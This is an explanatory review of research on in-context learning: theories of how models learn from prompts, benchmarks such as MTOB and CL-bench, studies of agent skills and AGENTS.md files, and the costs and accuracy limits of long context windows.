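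*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used experiments of this kind to separate two abilities. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the examples and then relying on what the model learned in training. Task learning means picking up a new connection between inputs and labels. When the labels are random, the model can use only recognition. To isolate learning, Pan and colleagues replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols and removed all wording that revealed the task.

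Recognition worked even in models with 350 million weights and improved little with larger models or more examples, while learning improved with both. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did about as well with arbitrary labels as with the real ones. The same model could not fully adopt reversed labels, which suggests that a new name for a category is easier to pick up than a contradictory one.

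However, the learning in these experiments is modest. A model that can already tell good reviews from bad only has to learn that "good" is now called "7". Pan and colleagues accept that this may be an advanced form of recognition.

Later work complicates the link with size. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models can't adopt reversed labels because the words' ordinary meanings are too strong. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights could learn reversed labels on some tasks. Training matters too. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on exercises in using definitions, the models became more accurate on prompts that reassign the meanings of labels.

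Following examples more closely is a disadvantage when they are wrong. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers a theoretical reason why noise distracts larger models more easily. They cover more features of the input, while smaller models concentrate on the most important ones.

### How many examples is an instruction worth?

Most prompts today describe a task and give few examples or none. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) extends the Bayesian account to descriptions. It treats a description as information about the prior and measures its value by the number of examples that would improve predictions by the same amount.

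Their test for language models is deliberately simple. The prompt lists a few numbers, which scatter around a hidden mean with a standard deviation of 60, and asks for the next one. The best answer is the hidden mean itself. A description adds, for instance, that the mean came from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 30. This is as precise as $c = 60^2/30^2 = 4$ examples. If the description gives the mean as $m$, and $n$ examples have the average $\bar{y}$, the best prediction is

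$$\frac{cm + n\bar{y}}{c + n}.$$

With four examples that average 550, the best prediction is (4 × 510 + 4 × 550)/8 = 530. If the description's standard deviation is 10 instead of 30, then $c = 36$ and the best prediction is 514.

All five models that could run with reasoning switched off made far too little use of the more precise description, getting less than a third of its ideal value. With reasoning on, four of six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, came very close to the ideal predictions. This shows that recent models can work out the Bayesian answer when they can write out intermediate steps. It is weaker evidence that they approximate Bayes' rule whenever they read a prompt, and the results without reasoning count against an exact match.

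Nguyen and colleagues also told the models that a description had a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The ideal value of the precise description then fell from about 35 examples to 5. They recommend giving examples alongside any instruction that might be wrong, so that the model can check one against the other.

In a separate experiment, small models trained on descriptions that were right 90 percent of the time continued to discount descriptions even when every one in the test was right. How much a model relies on an instruction can therefore depend on its training, even if the instruction is perfectly reliable.

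Much of the recent theory assumes that a model has already learned to make Bayesian predictions. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) makes this assumption and proves that the model's probability concentrates on the true task as the prompt includes more examples, at a rate that depends on the training data. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) builds a Bayesian model of large language models in practical settings, whereas earlier arguments mostly used toy settings.

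### Attention as gradient descent

On a rival account, the model does something much like training while it reads the prompt. Developers train models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) argues that attention layers can carry out such steps on a temporary model of the examples, while the language model's own weights stay fixed.

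A small case shows why this is possible. Suppose the prompt gives pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$, and the task is to find $w$ in $y = wx$. Start at $w = 0$ and measure the error by $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (y_i - wx_i)^2$. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$wx = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x).$$

A simplified attention head, one without the softmax, computes the same thing. The new input $x$ is the query, each $x_i$ is a key, each $y_i$ is a value, and the product $x_i x$ measures how well key and query match. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.2 and a new input of 3, gradient descent gives $w = 0.2 \times (2 + 8) = 2$ and predicts 6. Attention gives $0.2 \times (2 \times 3 + 4 \times 6) = 6$.

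In the 2022 experiments, small models trained on simple regression tasks either behaved much like gradient descent or had weights that matched the construction. Some did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for the curvature of the error. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), later theory showed that the best possible attention layer for such a task takes one step of a refined form of gradient descent, and that each layer in a stack can take one step.

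Those models were trained only on regression, whereas language models are trained on ordinary text, so critics doubted that the result applies to them. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) and *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) addressed this question, and *From Words to Numbers* (2024) still called it a matter of debate.

Reordering the examples does not change the sum above, but it did change GPT-3's accuracy. In the artificial setting of Xie and colleagues, reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 points. These results count against both the sum and the simplest Bayesian calculation, since multiplying the odds by 19 also gives the same result in any order.

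Recent versions of the gradient account are more careful. *Learning without training* (2025) describes a prompt's effect as an implicit update to the weights, meaning the model behaves as if its weights had changed. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) consider prompts that contain a model's earlier attempts and their scores. They prove that attention can combine the attempts in a way that parallels a standard reinforcement learning method, but the match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

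The Bayesian and gradient accounts don't necessarily conflict, since the gradient calculation might be how a model reaches the prediction it should make under the Bayesian account. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) notes that on linear problems, simplified models can carry out gradient steps and come close to the best Bayesian prediction. For large language models, the Bayesian account currently has more support from direct tests, though it explains little about the mechanism.

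### Turning an untuned model into an assistant

A prompt can shape a model's manner as well as its answers. A model that has only been pre-trained makes a poor assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made such a model a better assistant without changing its weights. They put 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's message. The assistant in these conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers had written them without much planning.

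The models continued in the same character. They often avoided harmful behaviour, even though none of the conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request. The prompt also made their output less toxic, and its effect on replies to toxic text was greater in larger models. It made small models worse at programming but improved the two largest, which had 13 and 52 billion weights.

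A model may infer a speaker from its prompt as well as a task. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) outlines the persona selection model, in which a language model learns to predict many kinds of character in pre-training, and post-training selects and refines one of them. On this view, 14 conversations with a helpful assistant are strong evidence about who is speaking, and the model infers the rest of the character, including a reluctance to do harm.

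*The Assistant Axis* (2026) supports part of this. It describes a direction in the internal numbers of two post-trained models that corresponds to the assistant character. When the researchers pushed the untuned versions in the same direction, those models tended to complete "My job is to" from the point of view of helpful kinds of people. The character seems to draw on human types already in the untuned model, with the idea of being an AI added later.

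Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) needed far less text in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They used a system prompt and three carefully styled examples, totaling 1,011 tokens. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers to 1,000 requests on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Untuned, instructions only | Untuned, with the three examples | Post-trained version |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
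| Mistral, 7 billion weights | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion weights | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Lin and colleagues also compared Llama 2 with its post-trained version one token at a time. The post-trained model's token was the untuned model's most likely token 77.7 percent of the time, and among its three most likely 92.2 percent of the time. The differences were mostly in words of style and caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". They took this as evidence that post-training mainly teaches a manner of answering, while the knowledge comes from pre-training.

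Both results probably make post-training look more superficial than it is. At each position, the untuned model was continuing an answer that the post-trained model had written so far. A single "cannot" near the start can determine the rest of the answer, but it counts as only one token. The three examples also imitated the layout and tone of ChatGPT's answers, which may have raised the grades, since the graders were models from the same family. However, human judges agreed with the graders in 87.8 percent of comparisons.

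### Why developers moved to post-training

A long prompt takes up space in the window and costs computation on every request. The prompt that Askell and colleagues used filled most of their models' 8,192-token window. Their remedy was context distillation, which trains a model to behave without the prompt as the original behaves with it. If $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is other text and $p_0$ is the original model, training adjusts the new weights $\theta$ to minimise

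$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

which measures how far the new model's predictions are from the original's.

Context distillation differs from training on the prompt. After reading the numbers from 1 to 63, a model expects 64. Fine-tuning a model on that list instead teaches it that such lists are common, so it doesn't expect 64 at the start of a new text. Context distillation worked about as well as the prompt on many tests, although people who compared the two slightly preferred the prompted model.

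Askell and colleagues had reasons to train a model besides saving space. They worried that a prompt might only get a model to imitate what it had seen in training, and so never exceed it. The model might also imitate an honest person without being honest about itself, for example by implying that it could book a flight. Training can use comparisons between better and worse answers, so the model learns what to avoid as well as what to do. In their experiments, learning from such rankings worked much better than imitating good examples, though it helped little when answers were simply right or wrong. Although Lin and colleagues succeeded with three examples, they thought programming, mathematics and work as an agent might still need training.

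Post-training also changes how a model responds to later prompts. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with versions that had received further training on instructions. The tuned models were better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the smallest model. But they were less likely to follow examples that reversed the ordinary meanings of labels. When answers were scored against the ordinary meanings, the tuned models never did worse than guessing, while one untuned model followed the reversed examples often enough to score only 31 percent.

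## Can a model learn something new from its prompt?

A model that picks up a task from a few examples may only be recognising something from its training. To test whether it can also learn from its prompt, researchers need material that was not in its training data. They have used the laws of fictional countries and a language almost absent from the web.

### A language from one grammar book

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues asked models to translate between Kalamang and English. The models could use a linguist's grammar of the language, a word list and a few hundred sentences with translations. The test is called MTOB, for "machine translation from one book".

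Tanzer and colleagues scored the translations with chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely the short runs of characters in a translation match those in a reference translation. The best models scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

The whole book didn't fit in the context windows of 2023, so the models worked from parts of it. A year later, Google put all the materials into Gemini 1.5 Pro's context window and reported that the model translated about as well as the person. Many people took this as proof that a model could study a textbook and use what it read.

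A grammar book contains explanations of things like word order, along with many sample sentences and their translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues tested the two separately in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024). Almost all of the improvement in translation came from the sample sentences, and they found no evidence that the models could use the explanations effectively when translating. Results for Nepali and Guarani were similar. A conventional translation model fine-tuned on sentence pairs did about as well as the language model given the book.

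Grammatical information did help with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. So the models had learned some Kalamang from their context, but mostly from examples. This makes MTOB weak evidence that a model can read a rule and apply it.

### Hundreds of examples

If most of a prompt's effect comes from its examples, adding more should help. GPT-3's context window held at most about 100 examples. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 1.5 Pro hundreds or thousands, and its performance improved on a wide range of tasks, including translation, summarising and mathematics.

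Some of these gains look like real learning. The largest GPT-3 model could not fully adopt reversed labels, but with enough examples Gemini 1.5 Pro did nearly as well with reversed labels as with ordinary ones. It also got better at classifying lists of numbers by an arbitrary rule, and at reporting whether a string of digits had so far contained an odd or even number of ones. It is hard to explain these improvements as recall of a familiar task. On some tasks, many examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning.

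Other gains probably involved little learning. On some reasoning problems, Agarwal and colleagues gave the model only a long list of questions, without solutions, and this often worked well too. The questions don't contain a method for answering them, so the model must have had the method already. The list presumably helped it identify the kind of problem.

### Learning from the prompt or from training

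The alternative to putting new facts in the prompt is to fine-tune the model on them. But a model fine-tuned on the sentence "Blicks are heavier than daxes" may fail when someone asks whether daxes are lighter than blicks.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared learning from context with fine-tuning in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They made up sets of facts, often with nonsense words so that the model's earlier knowledge couldn't help. A model received the same facts either in its context or through fine-tuning, and answered questions that required a reversal or a simple deduction. Overall, it generalised more flexibly from facts in its context, but fine-tuned models could handle reversals when the facts belonged to a larger, connected body of knowledge.

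One likely reason is that a model with both names in its prompt can relate them in either direction as it answers, whereas training on a sentence mainly teaches it to predict that sentence. Lampinen and colleagues report a result that fits this explanation. They had a model draw inferences from facts in its context, and fine-tuning generalised better when they added those inferences to the training data.

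This is encouraging for people who rely on prompts, but the deductions were short and the facts simple. Using a manual or a body of law requires longer deductions from more complex facts.

### Invented laws and unfamiliar manuals

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, built CL-bench to test how well models learn from that sort of material. Experts in the relevant fields wrote its 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. Some contexts are entirely invented, such as the complete legal system of a fictional country or a new programming language. Others alter real facts and definitions, or come from sources so recent or obscure that models are unlikely to know them. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours to write on average.

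The context contains everything a model needs, so it doesn't have to search for anything. In about half of the tasks, the question builds on the answer to an earlier question.

To check that the material was new, Dou and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the questions from 1,000 tasks without their contexts, and it solved 0.9 percent. With the contexts, it solved 23.7 percent of the full set, the best result among ten leading models, which averaged 17.2 percent.

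| What the context contains | Tasks | Average input (tokens) | Ten-model average | GPT-5.1 |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| Specialist knowledge, such as an invented legal system | 663 | 8,300 | 18% | 25.3% |
| Rules, such as those of a new game or programming language | 566 | 12,200 | 17% | 23.7% |
| Procedures, such as a product manual | 471 | 8,500 | 19% | 23.8% |
| Experimental data, observations or a simulated environment | 199 | 16,700 | 12% | 18.1% |

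The grammar book left open whether models can learn from explanations and rules. The rise from 0.9 to 23.7 percent shows that they can, at least some of the time, because most of these contexts don't consist of worked examples. It helps that an invented legal system is built from familiar parts, such as statutes and precedents, so the model can apply reasoning abilities it already has to the new knowledge.

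Running out of room in the context window can't explain the low scores, because the inputs average 10,400 tokens, about 1 percent of a million-token window, and the longest is 65,000. Scores fell as contexts grew, but most models solved only about 25 to 35 percent of the tasks even when contexts were under 4,000 tokens.

More thinking time raised GPT-5.1's score only slightly, from 21.2 percent at its lowest setting to 23.7 percent at its highest. The newer GPT-5.2 scored lower, at 18.1 percent. It often failed to follow chains of cause and effect in long contexts and broke explicit constraints in the material.

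### What the models got wrong

Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by type, and an answer could fall under more than one. Of GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55 percent ignored something in the context, 62 percent misused something in it, and 35 percent broke formatting instructions. Only 1.4 percent were refusals, usually because information was supposedly missing, although it never was. Stronger models ignored the context less often than weaker ones, 55 percent of the time compared with 66 percent for the weakest, but misused it about as often.

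One context is a manual for programming a fleet of delivery drones. The user wants to send hazardous material in gusting wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks with a function called `force_launch_override()`, which isn't in the manual. Gemini 3 Pro noticed that the function was missing and refused to use it, but the safe program it offered instead didn't fully follow the manual either. The program left out the request for airspace clearance, which the manual requires, and didn't specify which drone to send or where.

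Models scored lowest in the category with experimental data and simulations. Dou and colleagues attribute this to induction, since models have to discover a law in the data, whereas in the other categories they apply rules that the context states. The detailed scores only partly support this explanation. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1 percent of the tasks on experimental data, well above its overall average, but only 16.8 percent of those on observational data. Most models scored below 11 percent on simulated environments, where they often struggle to keep track of a complicated situation. The category as a whole also had the longest inputs.

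The form of the material seems to matter at least as much. Every model solved more than 29 percent of the tasks that required looking up and applying legal provisions, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40 percent. Scores were much lower when models had to give legal advice, where they had to identify the parties, weigh evidence and reach a judgment. Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 points lower on these tasks.

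### How bad is 23.7 percent?

CL-bench grades strictly. Each task has a list of requirements, 16.6 on average, and an answer that misses one of them counts as a failure. If a model met each requirement with probability $p$, independently of the others, it would solve a task of average length with probability $p^{16.6}$. For $p = 0.92$,

$$0.92^{16.6} \approx 0.25.$$

By this calculation, a model that gets 92 percent of the details right would solve only a quarter of the tasks, and GPT-5.1's score would look rather good.

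In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.1 at a medium setting and counted individual requirements. The model met 76.0 percent of the requirements and solved 22.6 percent of the tasks. If the requirements were independent, it would have solved a task of average length only about 1 percent of the time. So the requirements are far from independent. GPT-5.1 gets some tasks entirely right and makes several mistakes on others. Tasks with fewer requirements are also easier to complete.

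Most of the failed tasks missed more than one requirement, so Zhong and colleagues are too generous in describing most failures as near-misses. Their figures imply about 7,600 missed requirements across some 1,470 failed tasks, an average of about five per failure. Only 281 tasks failed by a single requirement, and counting those as solved would raise the score to about 37 percent. The strict rule therefore makes the models look worse than they are, but a more lenient one would still leave most tasks unsolved.

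Whether a single miss should count depends on what the model missed. GPT-5.2 correctly calculated the angle at which an electron entered a magnetic field, but failed the task because it didn't explain its assumption about the field's direction or give the units of the position variables. A teacher would probably have given it most of the marks. The missing airspace request in the drone program is more serious, because anyone who ran the program would be breaking the rules.

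There are two further reasons for caution. First, GPT-5.1 graded the answers, and it may be less reliable than its agreement with human annotators suggests. They agreed on more than 90 percent of 100 sampled answers, but when only about a fifth of answers pass, a grader that failed every answer would be right about 80 percent of the time. Second, Dou and colleagues had no people attempt the tasks, so nobody knows what a careful newcomer would score after reading the same pages, and that score might be well below 100 percent.

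### Finding the rules and following them

Zhong and colleagues also looked at what the missed requirements had in common and found that many had nothing to do with facts. For example, a 40,000-token context might describe how to monitor a stream of events and mention somewhere that a skipped event number calls for a warning with an exact wording. If the user then asks only for a log of anomalies, a model that notices the skipped number but words the warning differently fails that requirement.

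Of the requirements, 55 percent concerned local rules like this one, 23 percent concerned content, and the rest were ambiguous. About three quarters of the local rules could not be inferred from the user's question, but nearly all of them could be traced to the context. GPT-5.1 met 76.7 percent of the local rules and 73.4 percent of the content requirements, so it was no worse at the local rules. They account for most of the failures because there are so many of them.

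Of twelve existing methods, including several for finding relevant passages, the best raised the score by less than a point and most lowered it. This makes sense if the model fails because it overlooks rules the question doesn't point to, since a search based on the question will miss them too.

A four-step procedure worked better. The model lists the requirements it can find in the context, writes an answer, checks the answer against the list and fixes it. GPT-5.1's score rose from 22.6 to 28.1 percent. Gemini 3 Pro gained 6.2 points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B gained 5.3.

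The list itself caused the improvement. With a list from another task, GPT-5.1 fell below its original score, and a general request to criticise its own answer barely raised the score. Writing the list after the answer helped only a little.

The lists at least partly covered 94 percent of the requirements that the graders used. GPT-5.1's own list covered 83 percent of the requirements it still missed. In those cases, the model had listed the requirement but failed to meet it, so adding more information to the prompt would be pointless.

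### Newer scores

The 28.1 percent from July 2026 is higher than any score in the original study, though each answer took four calls to the model. LLM Stats' *CL-bench* page lists only one newer model, MiniMax M3, at 20.5 percent. A companion test called CL-bench Life uses messier material from everyday life, such as group chats and activity logs. According to besthub.dev's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?*, GPT-5.5 led with 22.2 percent, and twelve models averaged 14.5 percent.

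None of these figures covers the leading models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. CL-bench shows that the best models of late 2025 learned unreliably from a few dozen pages, but newer models may do better.

### Written guidance for agents

Outside of tests like CL-bench, many people now write this kind of material for agents to use at work. A common format is the skill, a folder with a file of instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or reference documents. The agent sees a short description of each skill and opens the ones it needs. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million skills in public collections and partner inventories.

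One study tested skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, from finance to cybersecurity. Each task came with skills that human contributors had selected or written, and a program checked the results. A skill could explain how to handle a class of problems but could not contain the solution to the task. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, the average success rate rose from 33.9 percent without skills to 50.5 percent with them.

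Every combination of model and software improved with skills, by between 4 and 26 points. MiniMax M3 with skills solved 53.0 percent of the tasks, slightly more than the much stronger GPT-5.5 solved without them in the same software. The software also mattered, since Claude Opus 4.7 with skills reached 61.2 percent in Claude Code but 53.1 percent in OpenHands.

The gains were largest in natural science, at 29 points, and smallest in software engineering and mathematics, at 12 and 10. Li and colleagues suggest that models already know the procedures in the last two fields from their training. The most useful skills held details that an agent could hardly guess, such as sensible default settings, oddities in a data source's layout, or the exact file format required for a result. On one task, detecting network intruders, the success rate rose from zero to 81.5 percent.

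These averages probably overstate how much skills help. The researchers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the benchmark over-represents work where guidance matters. They also didn't compare skills with other text of the same length. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a plan for a new benchmark, notes that nearly all the evidence comes from tests in which somebody had already picked the right skill. In practice, an agent has to choose from whatever is installed.

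### When guidance doesn't help

Li and colleagues also had three agents write their own skills before starting work. All three did worse than with no skills at all.

| Agent and model | No skills | Curated skills | Skills the agent wrote |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

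Sometimes the agent never opened the skill it had written, or spent effort writing it that should have gone to the task. Sometimes the skill presented false information as certain. An agent that writes instructions for itself in advance can draw only on its weights and the files it has, so there is little reason to expect the instructions to contain new knowledge. Notes that an agent writes after trying a task could be more useful because they can record what happened, but this experiment didn't test them.

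Extra guidance from people could be useless too. Tasks with up to three skills gained 18 or 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10. Skills of compact or standard length added 19 to 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive ones added 0.7. These comparisons are between different tasks, so part of the pattern may arise because people write more about harder problems. But on 13 of the 87 tasks, skills lowered the success rate. Recordings of the agents' work suggest that the skill had prescribed a complicated procedure where a simple one would do, replaced a better approach the agent would have taken by itself, or led the agent to a tool it couldn't get to work.

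Many software projects include written guidance for coding agents in a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads before it starts. The file typically describes the project's layout, tools and conventions. Companies that make coding agents recommend such files, and more than 60,000 public projects have one.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether the files help. They ran four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such a file. Each agent did each task with the developers' file, with a file it had generated itself, and with no file. They also tested generated files on 300 tasks from well-known projects.

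The generated files did not help. Success rates fell by 0.5 percent on the well-known projects and by 2 percent on the others, though both drops could easily be due to chance. Costs rose by 20 and 23 percent. With the developers' own files, the success rate rose by 2.4 percent, which could also be due to chance ($p = 0.21$). However, these files did significantly better than the generated ones ($p = 0.038$).

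The agents followed the instructions in the files well, so they ran more tests and explored more of the code, which caused the extra cost. Overviews of the project didn't help, presumably because an agent can find out how a project is organised by looking at it.

The experiment may understate how much the developers' files help. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite each task as a precise specification, which left less for a file to add. They also counted a solution as successful if it passed the tests. A file that gets an agent to follow the team's naming rules could help the team without affecting whether the tests pass. A small benefit would also be hard to detect with 138 tasks.

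Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, varied how the guidance reached the agent, for example by loading the whole file or by hinting where to look things up. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide for developers, lists both studies as null or conflicting evidence on whether context files help.

The difference from SkillsBench is smaller than it looks, because software engineering was already one of the fields where skills helped least in that benchmark, and the skills that helped most supplied something the agent could not have worked out. Gloaguen and colleagues similarly advise leaving the generated overview out of AGENTS.md and including only what an agent needs and won't find in the project's existing documentation, such as an unusual convention.

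## Does a longer window give a model more it can use?

Models usually become less accurate as the input grows, often long before the window is full, and every token in the window takes memory and computation. These are reasons to keep an AGENTS.md file short even when the window holds a million tokens.

### What a token costs

The computation for full attention grows with the square of a prompt's length. Memory grows only in proportion to length, but it can still be the tighter limit because the KV cache has to store every token's keys and values.

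In a model with $L$ layers, $h$ key-value heads per layer, heads of size $d$ and $b$ bytes per number, each token adds $2Lhdb$ bytes to the cache. The 2 is there because every head stores both a key and a value. With 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 2 bytes per number,

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 328 kilobytes for a piece of text that may be a single comma. A million tokens need 328 gigabytes. These are the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. The weights take up 140 gigabytes at the same precision, so the cache for a million tokens would be more than twice the size of the model. It would fill four of Nvidia's H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each, and spill onto a fifth. Users can share one copy of the weights, but each needs a separate cache.

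Willison (2024) quotes a similar estimate by the company Magic for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights. At 100 million tokens, one user's cache would need 638 H100s. People who use a model through a developer's service pay by the token. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so reading a full window once costs about $8.

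Several changes to the architecture reduce these requirements. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key-value head. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 64 query heads in each layer, and without sharing, its cache for a million tokens would need 2.6 terabytes.

Sparse attention mainly saves computation. In Subquadratic's Savant, an attention layer uses 1/23 of the computation of ordinary attention at 128,000 tokens, and the saving grows with input length. The model starts its reply after 10 seconds with an input of a million tokens and after 45 seconds with four million. If the time had grown with the square of the length, the longer input would have taken nearly three minutes. However, a sparse attention model generally still has to store all the keys and values, because any position may be relevant later.

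Linear attention and state-space layers, such as Mamba, also save memory. They compress everything the model has read into a set of numbers that stays the same size however long the text is, so they can't preserve the exact wording of an unlimited text. Many recent models are therefore hybrids, in which some layers use ordinary attention and the rest use a method that needs less memory. If only a quarter of the 80 layers in the example above used ordinary attention, the cache for a million tokens would shrink to 82 gigabytes. *UNREAL* (Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2026) includes experiments on two hybrids, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning.

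### Searching for a sentence

The oldest common test of a long window is single-fact search, also called "needle in a haystack", in which the tester hides a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. Early models often failed. According to Willison's collection *18 posts tagged "long-context"* (2025), Claude 2.1, a 2023 model with a window of 200,000 tokens, scored 27 percent on Anthropic's version. When Anthropic began the model's reply with a phrase introducing the most relevant sentence, the score rose to 98 percent. The text and the question had not changed, so the model had already been able to find the sentence.

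*Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that models retrieved information much less accurately from the middle of a long input than from its beginning or end, according to the summary in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026). In 2024, Anthropic recommended putting long documents at the top of the prompt and the question at the end, which had improved answers by up to 30 percent in its tests.

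Later models score almost perfectly on single-fact search, so researchers have made harder tests. Mai and Attia describe two in *HELM Long Context*. RULER has 13 tasks, some of which require a model to follow a chain of references or combine facts from many places. In OpenAI's MRCR, a user repeats the same request several times in a long conversation, and the model has to reproduce, say, the second poem about tapirs. The question's wording matches every tapir poem equally well, so the model also has to count them.

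NoLiMa, from 2025, removes the words that match between the question and the text. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text contains the sentence "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To find the sentence, the model has to use knowledge from its weights to connect the opera house with Dresden.

*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports scores for two small models on both NoLiMa and a question-answering task from RULER. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

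| Input length (tokens) | Qwen2.5-7B, RULER | Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | Qwen3-4B, RULER | Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| 4,000 | 86.4 | 36.7 | 85.2 | 30.6 |
| 8,000 | 82.4 | 32.9 | 80.0 | 19.4 |
| 16,000 | 80.8 | 27.2 | 77.0 | 10.3 |
| 32,000 | 77.0 | 17.2 | 75.4 | 4.0 |

As the context grows from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B lose only about a tenth of their score on RULER. On NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B loses more than half its score and Qwen3-4B loses almost all of it. The low NoLiMa scores at 4,000 tokens probably reflect gaps in small models' knowledge of subjects such as opera houses, but those gaps are the same at every length, so they can't explain the decline.

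In 2025 Chroma, which makes a database for AI applications, tested 18 leading models on tasks kept simple so that length would be the only difficulty. In some, models had to find a hidden sentence that matched the question in meaning but not in wording, and Chroma varied the surrounding text. In another, they only had to copy out a series of repeated words. Performance declined well before the models reached their advertised limits.

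Chroma's report popularized the term "context rot", which a user of the forum Hacker News had coined in June 2025. The user meant that a model's work gets worse as a conversation fills up with distractions and dead ends, and had noticed this at around 100,000 tokens with Gemini 2.5. Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool aider, had complained of much the same thing that January. In his experience, every model got confused above 25,000 to 30,000 tokens and stopped following its system prompt.

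The decline is worse for some kinds of task than others. In *Needle Threading*, Roberts and colleagues tested 17 models and found that many could follow several threads of information through a long input at once with little loss in performance, though the length they could use was often much shorter than advertised.

Long-context tests can also ask a model to find what is missing. AbsenceBench does this by giving the model a document and a copy with parts removed. In the results Willison reproduces, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 96 percent on lists of numbers but only 40 percent on changes to computer code. The researchers hypothesize that attention has trouble with deletions because a deleted line leaves no token to attend to.

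### When the model has found everything

A model that wrongly answers a question about a long text may have failed to find the relevant passage, or it may have found the passage and reasoned badly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to distinguish these two failures. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, put the facts at the start of the input and the question at the end, and filled the space between with essays. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question, and counted any difference from the original as a failure.

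When filler lengthened the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, about as many as without the filler, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2 percent.

The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell by at least 7 percent at 30,000 spaces. In one example, x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46. After 25,000 spaces, the model worked out that x2 was 100, but three lines later wrote that it didn't have the value of x2.

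Finally, they masked the filler so that the model couldn't attend to it. The model then attended to exactly the same words as in the short version, but with a gap of up to 30,000 positions between the facts and the question.

| Task | Llama, no gap | Llama, 30,000 masked | Mistral, no gap | Mistral, 30,000 masked |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| Adding three variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
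| General knowledge | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

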